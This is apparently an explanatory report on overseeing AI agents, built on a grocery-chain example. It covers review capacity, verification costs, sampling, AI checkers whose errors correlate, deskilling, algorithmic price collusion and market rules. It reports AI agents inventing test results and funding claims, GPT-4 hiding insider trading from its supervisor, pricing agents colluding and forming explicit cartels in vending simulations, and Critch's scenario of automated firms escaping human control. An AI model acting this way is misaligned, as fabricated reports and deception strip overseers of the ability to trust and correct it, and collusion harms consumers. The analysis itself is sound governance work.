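Catching one more bad order a day would take about 27 extra hours of review. That is too much time to spend preventing some wasted pumpkins, but perhaps not too much to keep contaminated yoghurt off the shelves, so the chain could use the cautious setting only for food safety. With both stages, about one in six orders that reach the reviewer is bad, which gives her a reason to keep looking. The error rates come from coding and are based partly on only 52 cases, so the chain would have to measure its own. Nobody would approve the orders that the software passed, so the chain would have to check a sample of them afterwards to find mistakes.

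A trial at Microsoft suggests that this kind of sorting helps. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the company's AI agent on emails that users had reported as possible fraud. Analysts who worked with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The gain came partly from the agent's ranking of the emails and partly from its explanations.

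The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the agent. If the agent writes, "Chiller working, cream needed for the weekend," she can only judge whether that sounds plausible. Her screen should show the temperature directly from the chiller and the stock count from the store. For an unusual order, she should be able to call the store manager. Asking her to write down her own view before she sees the agent's is worth trying, but the farming trial suggests this offers limited protection, because many analysts abandoned views they had already stated.

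The chain must also give reviewers enough time. At two minutes per order, one reviewer can handle at most 240 orders in an eight-hour day, and fewer if she makes phone calls. If 600 arrive before a holiday, the managers need more reviewers or a rule about which orders can wait. They should not let the software approve orders automatically when the queue is long, because a fault that produces thousands of strange orders would then get past the reviewer. The drop after 50 requests in Anthropic's study also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, though the study cannot show whether a break would restore their attention.

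Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. Like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, a grocery reviewer has little reason to refuse if every refusal means an empty shelf and a complaint from the store. The chain can make refusals less disruptive by automatically replacing a rejected order with last week's quantity, unless the reviewer cancels the delivery. She should also report to someone who is not responsible for the margin, and the chain should not judge her by how many orders she clears in an hour.

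## Checking results when machines produce more than people can read

Most of the grocery chain's orders go out without anyone's approval, so people can find mistakes only afterwards. Verification means checking whether finished work meets the principal's intent. It has some advantages over approval, because the goods have arrived and nobody is waiting for an answer. But at two minutes per order, five reviewers can read only 1,200 of the day's 10,000 orders.

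### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that once AI agents can do most work cheaply, what limits an economy is people's capacity to verify it. Their model lines up all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task *i*,

cost to automate = *i* / *K*,

where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge that machines can use. As *K* grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate. The other cost is

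cost to verify = *wt* / *S*.

Here *w* is an expert's wage, *S* is the stock of human experience, and *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good. That time can range from milliseconds for a faulty program to years for a bad investment. Catalini and colleagues count this delay as a cost because an expert who vouches for the work is responsible for it until the result is known.

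Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than some budget. These two thresholds divide work into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example from the grocery chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Ordering lettuce, since waste and empty shelves soon reveal mistakes |
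| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Planning where to open stores over the next ten years |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a chiller |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Keeping a town's goodwill after closing its store |

Suppose agents can cheaply do 80% of tasks, people can afford to verify 50%, and 45% meet both conditions. The verifiable share is then 45%, and the Runaway Risk Zone is the 35% that agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the first two figures, 80 − 50 = 30 points, the measurability gap. The gap is smaller than the risk zone because the 50% that people can afford to verify includes 5% that agents cannot do cheaply.

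The model measures harm by multiplying the volume of agents' work by the share nobody verifies and by how far the work departs from what people want. If the grocery chain checked 300 orders a day, the harm would be roughly 10,000 × 0.97 × 0.001, or 9.7 bad orders that nobody catches.

Some of the model's results follow directly from the two formulas. More computing power expands what agents can do cheaply, and a loss of human experience shrinks what people can afford to verify. The prediction that the gap will keep widening also assumes that computing power lowers only the cost of automation, not the cost of verification. If AI tools also help people spot failures sooner, *t* falls and the gap may shrink. Catalini and colleagues accept this, but treat such tools as an investment that society has to choose to make.

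The paper also counts any check that a machine can perform reliably, such as a software test, as execution. Verification then means only the checking left to people, so it looks like a bottleneck almost by definition. The paper doesn't fit its model to data, and it only sketches several extensions, including the one about AI checking AI.

### Why firms release unchecked work

A firm may profit from leaving work unchecked even if it knows that some of the work is wrong. Suppose a grocery chain pays reviewers $30 an hour to check orders, each check takes two minutes, and one order in 1,000 is bad. Each check costs $1, so the chain spends $1,000 for each bad order it finds. Suppose also that a check always catches the mistake in time to prevent the damage. If a bad order would cost the chain $600 on average, checking every order loses money. If the same order would also cost shoppers and suppliers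 $900, the total harm is $1,500 and society would gain from the checks, but the chain still has no financial reason to pay for them.

Catalini and colleagues derive the same result for many competing firms. Each firm bears only a fraction of the harm from its unchecked work, and the smaller the fraction, the less it spends on checking. Firms also learn from one another's tools and mistakes, so each has a reason to let others pay for that learning. Legal liability could make each firm bear more of the harm it causes. The current size of the fraction is an empirical question, and it surely differs between industries.

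Leaving work unchecked is not always a market failure, though. If a bad order did $600 of harm in total, reading every order would waste money from anyone's point of view.

### What software companies' records show

Software development offers the best data because programmers record each change and each review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it takes effect. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, about 1.5 times, because other things were also changing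 at the company.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

In absolute terms, people were checking more than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that drew a written comment from a reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99, much as the model would predict.

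The fall in the cost of automation is harder to see. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19. That was still cheap compared with an engineer's time, and the tool was probably doing more of the work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined how AI tools affected the writing, release and use of software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With the full range of AI tools, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in the main app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

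Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which machine output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If a stage of production gives the two equal weight, its output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is what the machines supply and *H* is human effort. Start with both at 1. If *X* rises to 2.8, which is an increase of 180%, output rises by 24%. If *X* rises without limit, output still rises by only 26%, because the human part holds it back.

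This supports the idea that people are the bottleneck, though developers may be short of good ideas or customers rather than time for checking. A single release can contain any amount of code, so the 30% figure doesn't mean that most of the new code is unused. To the extent that work does wait for people, firms are not rushing it out unchecked. He and colleagues found more sign of unchecked work going through at their company, which kept merging most of its pull requests as human review decreased.

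Evidence from other companies and projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests that people reviewed stayed at about 80% for those that showed no trace of AI. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in projects that were active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the work of four out of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human work.

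The strongest evidence against the model's gloomier predictions comes from code quality at the company He and colleagues studied. Reverts, which are changes that cancel earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. If much of the unreviewed code had been bad, developers should have had to undo more of it. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to start fixing a bug in the same project than to start a new feature.

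Perhaps the old reviews had caught few serious faults, or the AI reviewers caught about as many. The faults may also still be in the code, undetected. He and colleagues warn that many defects never lead to a revert, and that reverts don't measure whether code will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features, but nobody knows whether the bugs were old or new.

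Catalini and colleagues can reply that hidden faults take time to surface. But they could say this however long failures stayed rare, so data can count against their model only if there is a deadline. If companies that cut human review have no more failures by 2028 than those that kept it, the reply will look weak.

### How many orders to check

Since nobody can read everything, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check samples. If a share *p* of orders is wrong and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad order is

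1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 300, this is 26%. To reach 95%, the reviewer would need to check about 3,000 orders, which would take 100 hours. If exactly ten of a single day's 10,000 orders are wrong, about 2,600 checks are enough, because the reviewer never picks the same order twice. Even 3,000 checks would find only three of the ten on average.

A random sample is much better at showing that something has broken. If a fault raises the error rate to 1%, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad order. But a clean sample of 300 shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of orders are wrong, so the chain could still be placing nearly 100 bad orders a day.

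Sampling also becomes harder as the agents improve. The two-stage filter that caught 8.3 of every ten bad orders would still let through about 1.7 a day, among some 9,950 good ones. A reviewer would have to check about 17,500 of the orders that passed to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

The managers can do better by choosing which orders to check. Suppose eight of the day's ten bad orders are among 500 risky orders, which are unusually large, come from a new supplier or go to a store with a recent equipment fault. A team with time for 300 checks could divide those checks in several ways.

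| How the team uses its 300 checks | Bad orders found per day, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.3 | 26% |
| All on risky orders | 4.8 | Over 99.9% |
| 250 on risky orders, 50 at random from the rest | 4.0 | 99.6% |

Checking only risky orders finds the most mistakes, as long as the managers are right about what is risky. Their list will come mostly from past mistakes, and a new fault could appear in orders that aren't on it. If the error rate among ordinary orders rose to 1%, checking 50 of them at random each day would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad order within six days. The managers should also keep the two sets of results separate, because finding four bad orders in 250 risky ones, a rate of 1.6%, is a poor guide to the error rate among the other 9,500.

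### Inspection and complaints

The chain could save most of this work by waiting for complaints from its 200 store managers, who see the deliveries anyway and together know far more about their stores than five reviewers at head office. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) described a similar choice for legislatures in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. They compared active inspection of government agencies to police patrols, and reliance on citizens and interest groups to fire alarms. They argued that Congress had good reason to rely on alarms, which took less time and effort, so a shortage of patrols did not prove that it was neglecting its job.

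Whether an alarm goes off depends on who notices the fault and what they gain by reporting it.

| Fault | Would inspection find it? | Would anyone complain? |
|---|---|---|
| Cream for a store with a broken chiller | A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including the order | Yes, the store manager, probably the same day |
| A supplier charging 5% too much for all its cheese | Yes, if the reviewer compares prices | Probably not, as the supplier gains and the stores never see the bill |
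| Contaminated yoghurt | Only with a laboratory test | Yes, but after people fall ill |
| Too little baby formula in one store | Not from the order, which looks normal | Some parents would, while others would just go elsewhere |

Complaints also fail when nobody with power acts on them. Robodebt drew many complaints, but the government kept using income averaging for years. Many people who repaid money under the scheme had no easy way to know that the calculation was unlawful.

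Random checks can show how many mistakes go unreported. Suppose one week's checks find six bad orders, and store managers had already reported two of them. This suggests that managers report about a third of mistakes, though with only six cases the true share could be quite different. If managers in some stores report a much smaller share than those in others, they may have given up reporting, and a visit would be more useful than another reminder.

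### Reports written by the agents

The agents' own account of what they did is the easiest information to get and the least safe to rely on. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, and staffed it with AI agents. In a *Wired* article that November, he described a phone call in which Ash, the agent acting as chief technology officer, reported that user testing had finished and that the product's mobile performance was up 40%. There had been no testing, and Ash had made the figure up. Another agent claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure sum from investors.

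The agents' made-up statements then spread through the company's records. They went into the notes that the agents used as memory, and the agents later treated those notes as fact. A manager who checked Ash's report against Ash's notes would have found no discrepancies.

Ratliff noticed because he knew that the company had no testers. A grocery manager reading "all stores restocked, waste down 4%" has no similar knowledge to check the report against. False reports also don't always come from confusion. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, traded on inside information and then hid the real reason from its supervisor. Both examples involve older models, and they show that false reports can happen but not how often.

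People who check finished orders therefore need independent records as much as approvers do, and by then they also have the supplier's invoice and the scans from the loading dock. The agents' explanations are still useful, because reviewers can use them to decide which of these records to look at.

### Using AI to check AI

Software can read all 10,000 orders, so one AI system can check another's work. How well this works depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of bad orders. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 4%, or on average 0.4 of the ten bad orders each day. If the second misses half of what the first misses, one bad order a day gets through. If it misses everything the first misses, two get through, as many as with one checker.

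The errors of different AI models overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the checker from another vendor gives less protection than it would if the models' errors were independent.

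In *VeriHarness* (2026), an AI model attempted each task ten times, and a checking step then challenged the claims that all ten attempts shared. In some cases, every attempt was wrong and the checking step upheld the error.

Catalini and colleagues build this danger into their model as a penalty that makes agents drift further from what people want when AI does the checking. They assume the penalty is large. The evidence supports its direction, but nobody has measured its size in a working business. People can also make some of the same errors as a machine, as they did in Anthropic's planted-command study.

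A checker does better when it looks at what happened as well as what the agent wrote. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) scored checkers with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true positives found) into a score with a maximum of 1. A checker that read only the agent's response scored no higher than 0.70 with any of eight models. One that retrieved the relevant evidence for each requirement reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97 with the strongest model.

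Training an AI checker to gather evidence can improve its accuracy more than using a bigger model. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested checkers on agents that operate computer screens. Ordinary AI judges, from a small model up to GPT-5.4, agreed with the correct verdict 68% to 70% of the time. A small model trained to investigate for itself reached 74%, so it still gave the wrong verdict in about one case in four.

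Repeating the check has uneven results. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an AI critic reviewed coding agents' work and the agents revised it. On average, a second round of review raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.6%, but accuracy reached only 66.1% after four rounds. One model's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 70.2% after the second round, while another's fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

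For the grocery chain, this suggests giving the checker direct access to chiller temperatures, stock counts and invoices before paying for a larger model or a second opinion. People should draw their own random sample from the orders the checker has passed. If the checker chooses the sample, they will miss the mistakes it doesn't detect.

### Whether people can still judge the work

All of this relies on someone who can tell a bad order from a good one. In Catalini and colleagues' model, people gain that ability by doing the work, so automating the work gradually removes it. They call this the missing junior loop, because beginners lose the routine jobs from which they used to learn. In the simplest version, experience changes each year by

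time spent working + time spent practising − *dS*,

where *d* is the rate at which existing experience fades. Experience settles where gains and losses balance, at working time plus practice time, divided by *d*.

Suppose the grocery chain's buyers spend half their time placing orders, do no separate practice, and lose a tenth of their experience a year. Their experience settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If agents cut the time buyers spend ordering to 0.05, their experience will eventually fall to 0.5, and checking will cost ten times as much. The decline is slow enough to miss, because after ten years experience is still about 2.2 and checking costs 2.3 times what it did. To keep their experience at 5, the buyers would have to spend 45% of their time practising on orders the chain doesn't need.

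This version leaves out the possibility that people learn from checking. A reviewer who calls stores about strange orders all day surely learns something about buying. What she learns may also help the software, because every order she rejects becomes a training example. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse, because experts who check the machines' work also train their own replacements.

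Beginners may be losing job opportunities. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Young people who are not hired cannot learn on the job, although the figure doesn't measure how much they would have learned.

Medicine offers more direct evidence of skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only months. But the study wasn't randomized, and the clinics' workload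 or mix of patients may have changed at the same time.

Using AI may also make people learn new skills less well. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar coding library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write everything, but they chose how to use it, so the way they used it may not explain the difference. The quiz came straight after the task, so the study did not measure what either group would know a year later.

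The two studies give the grocery managers reason to have people keep placing some orders, though neither measures how well people judge an AI's work after years of doing little else. Buyers could place all the orders for ten of the 200 stores, moving to a different ten every few months. At three minutes an order, 500 orders a day would take 25 hours, or about three full-time buyers. The chain would keep a few people who know what a sensible order looks like, and it could compare waste and empty shelves in their stores with those in the other 190.

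## Governing markets in which many automated firms interact

Suppose the grocery managers and three rival chains in the same towns have each written a good goal, capped their agents' spending and arranged for people to check the results. Each chain's managers control their own system's goal, but nobody has chosen how the four systems together will affect food prices or the farms that supply all four chains.

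Economists' standard reason not to worry about the combined result of many firms' decisions is the first welfare theorem, which holds only under certain conditions. When these are met, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off, even though nobody planned it. Perrier (2026) sets out the conditions in *Post-AGI Economies*. First, buyers and sellers must take prices as given. Pricing software that learns how rivals respond to its prices already breaks this condition. Second, markets must price everything that affects people's welfare, including side effects. Third, the people who choose must be the people whose welfare counts, but an AI agent may choose for someone while pursuing slightly different goals.

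### How pricing programs learned to keep prices high

Four chains sell similar yoghurt that costs each of them $1 a pot. If they compete, they charge $1.33 and each earns about $8,000 a week. A single owner of all four would charge $2.05 and earn about $20,000 from each. (The proportions come from a simulated market in Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.) Economists measure how far sellers have moved from the first outcome towards the second with the profit gain:

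(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If each chain earns $17,000, the profit gain is 9,000 / 12,000, or 75%.

A chain that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05 earns about $34,000 that week, which is $14,000 extra. But if its rivals respond with two weeks of competitive prices, it loses $12,000 in each of them, more in total than it gained from the cut. Sellers who expect this response can keep prices high without speaking to one another. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on such rewards and punishments.

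Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover this for themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates, *Q*, of the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. With two sellers, 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period the program updates one of them:

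new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + δ × best *Q* in the next situation).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profits. The program tries random prices often at first and less often over time.

The programs' average profit gain was 70% to 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could not communicate. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a while before both gradually returned to high prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a price cut, made only modest gains. With three or four sellers, the gain was smaller but still substantial.

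Critics doubt that pricing programs would learn to collude in a real market. The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested needed 850,000 periods on average to settle on a strategy at the midpoint of the settings tried. That would take about 19 months for a seller that changed its price every minute, and 2,300 years for one that changed it daily. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) objects that the programs experiment at no cost because their profits are counted only afterward. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

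Others suspect that the programs fail to discover that a price cut would be profitable. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reviews this debate over "spurious" collusion, which can arise when programs experiment too little. Calvano and colleagues had looked for such failures and found that, in the experiment they examined most closely, each program was responding as well as possible to the other in about half the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect responses was only about 0.2%.

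### Prices set by language models

Language models avoid the long training period because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent received recent prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told how demand worked or that its competitor was a machine.

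Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for pricing agents, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability". The other invited risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both, but the first wording led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The second wording's hint about demand does not explain the difference, because agents given the first wording also said, when asked, that a lower price sells more. Bargaining style made little difference in Anthropic's Project Deal, but these results suggest that a manager could raise prices for a whole town by adding a harmless-sounding line about protecting profits.

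To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation, since just 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned them. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

In these experiments both sellers usually ran the same model. Lee put four sellers in each market, using cheap models from four vendors with reasoning set as low as possible, and ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price in this market is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

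| Models running the four sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Markets that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers had the lowest profit gain and the highest prices. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, so a regulator who looked only at profits would have mistaken this for competition. Four of the Gemini markets stayed stuck at $3.00, the price at which Gemini always opened, and the sellers earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Economists might call it a failure to optimise, but shoppers would pay the same price whichever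 description was right.

Using models from four different vendors seems to help, although the drop in profit is no longer statistically significant once Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures. Mixing Gemini with Claude made the outcome worse. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices high while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more, so the firm that keeps prices high may not be the one that profits from it.

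The way a firm connects a model to its market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller takes every sale. In that market, most ordinary learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Language models that set a price every period, after seeing their rivals' past prices, could keep prices high. But when the models saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally revised a range of prices to draw from, prices moved towards the competitive level. The grocery chains could therefore buy the same model, give it the same goal and still get different prices.

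Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose when both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That fits the experiments, although the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software.

### Cartels among vending machines

Agents that can write to one another sometimes agree on prices openly. Futurism describes Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena as a simulation in which AI models run competing vending machines at one location. According to Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 told one rival that it and another competitor were "coordinating pricing to avoid a race to the bottom", and proposed $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this later model still joined cartels, but less than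 its predecessors. But *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

In a July 2026 round, the machines' operators were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, recounts that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed. According to TechFeed, it finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

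The score in these tests is the money left at the end, so breaking competition law doesn't lower a model's score. Few runs are public, and models may behave differently when they think the customers are real. This kind of collusion is easier for enforcers to act against than the kind in the pricing experiments, because an email that proposes a minimum price is evidence of an agreement, and the agents in those experiments never made one.

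### When automated traders react to one another

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At one point the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. In their official report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to an investment fund that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices. The fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

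High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume without adding many lasting buyers, and under the 9% rule another 27,000 contracts of volume meant the program had to sell about 2,400 more. So the program sold faster as real demand fell. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

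An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, the disruption had spread to individual shares. Some sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

People still dispute how much the fund's sale mattered. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he intended to cancel. Kirilenko and colleagues found in a 2017 study that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. If so, programs working normally made the crash worse, whereas at Knight Capital one firm's software malfunctioned.

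The market-wide halt did not trigger that day because it required a 10% fall. Before 3:25 p.m., US exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges also apply price bands to individual shares. For a large company, the band is usually 5% either side of the average price over the past five minutes, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the quoted price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

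Trading halts can make market disruptions worse. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder to value funds when some of the shares they held were not trading. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after investors appeared to rush to sell before trading stopped.

A wholesale food exchange could use price bands, which halt trading when a price moves too far, to stop its agents from bidding up pumpkins in a few minutes. But halts do little about collusion, because it can raise prices slowly. A price that rises 1% a day for 60 days increases by 82% without reaching a 5% band around a five-minute average.

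### Firms that trade mainly with each other

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a slower failure. In this scenario, companies replace managers and then other workers with AI systems because the systems are faster and cheaper. Automated firms prefer to deal with one another, since people slow them down. Eventually mines, factories, power plants and transport companies form what Critch calls a production web, in which each firm pursues its own production or profit goal. Boards no longer understand the network well enough to redirect it, and any firm that slows down loses business. The web gradually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

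This requires machines that can do every essential job, including building and repairing other machines. It also requires that speed bring a decisive advantage, and that owners and governments fail to agree on limits while they still can.

The obvious reply is that firms need customers. However long a supply chain becomes, somebody has to buy the yoghurt at the end. Suppose that firms use a share *a* of all output as supplies for making other things, and that the rest goes to people's consumption, *C*, and to new machines and buildings, *I*. Then

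total output = (*C* + *I*) / (1 − *a*).

If *a* is 0.9, *C* is $100 million and *I* is zero, total output is $1 billion. People buy only a tenth of it, but if they halve their purchases, output halves too. A high volume of trade between machines therefore does not show that people have lost control.

The reply fails if investment (*I*) stops depending on consumption (*C*). If consumer sales fall by $50 million and firms order $50 million more in new machines from each other, output can stay at $1 billion. Firms normally would not place those orders, because investors expect the machines to make something that people will buy. In Critch's scenario, firms keep expanding because their systems pursue expansion.

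Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can make goods for people or copies of themselves, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest. If buyers cannot perfectly tell the mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The result shows that prices alone may not protect people, but it depends on machines that reproduce, which no firm yet sells.

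Competition hurts a grocer that stocks what nobody wants, but it also hurts an owner who takes money out while rivals reinvest theirs. Customers may also have less influence if they shop through AI agents. Hadfield and Koh note that prices can still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are unrelated. If millions of agents share a bias, or a seller learns to manipulate them, firms will respond to the agents' choices instead of what shoppers want.

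### Rules for the whole market

Authorities have several ways to influence what automated firms do together.

| Rule | Who sets the market's goal | How they enforce it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on shared pricing algorithms | Legislators and courts, who want rivals to price independently | Lawsuits by governments and customers | Separate agents that keep prices high |
| Halts and price bands | Exchanges and their regulator, who want orderly trading | Exchange software stops trades automatically | Slow changes and private deals |
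| Identification of agents | Nobody, since it serves the other rules | The marketplace refuses unidentified agents | Harm by properly identified agents |
| Separated trial market | The body that designs it | The operator controls who and what may enter or leave | Problems that appear only at full scale |

The best-known case about shared pricing concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to help them keep rents high. In November 2025 the department submitted a proposed settlement to the court. Under its terms, RealPage, which admitted no wrongdoing, would accept a court-appointed monitor and train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, which would make it harder to match rivals' current rents.

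Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. RealPage challenged the law in federal court as a restriction on speech. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing a business into adopting the algorithm's price.

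Neither approach clearly covers four grocers whose separate agents watch public prices and settle at $2.05, because US law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement. Telling the agents not to collude may not help either. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this in simulated two-firm markets. According to Lee's summary, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

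*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that fixed fines do not grow with the overcharge, whereas damages do. A chain that earns an extra $9,000 a week from high yoghurt prices recovers a $200,000 fine in about 22 weeks. If it had to repay customers for every week of overcharging, the amount it owed would grow with its extra earnings, so it could not recover the penalty by overcharging for longer.

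Identification helps investigators find out who did what. European Union law requires trading venues to be able to identify algorithmic orders, the algorithm behind each one and the person responsible for the order. A wholesale food market could require the same of buying agents. The results of Lee and of Bichler and colleagues suggest that the market should also record which model each agent runs, how often it changes prices and what information it has about its rivals.

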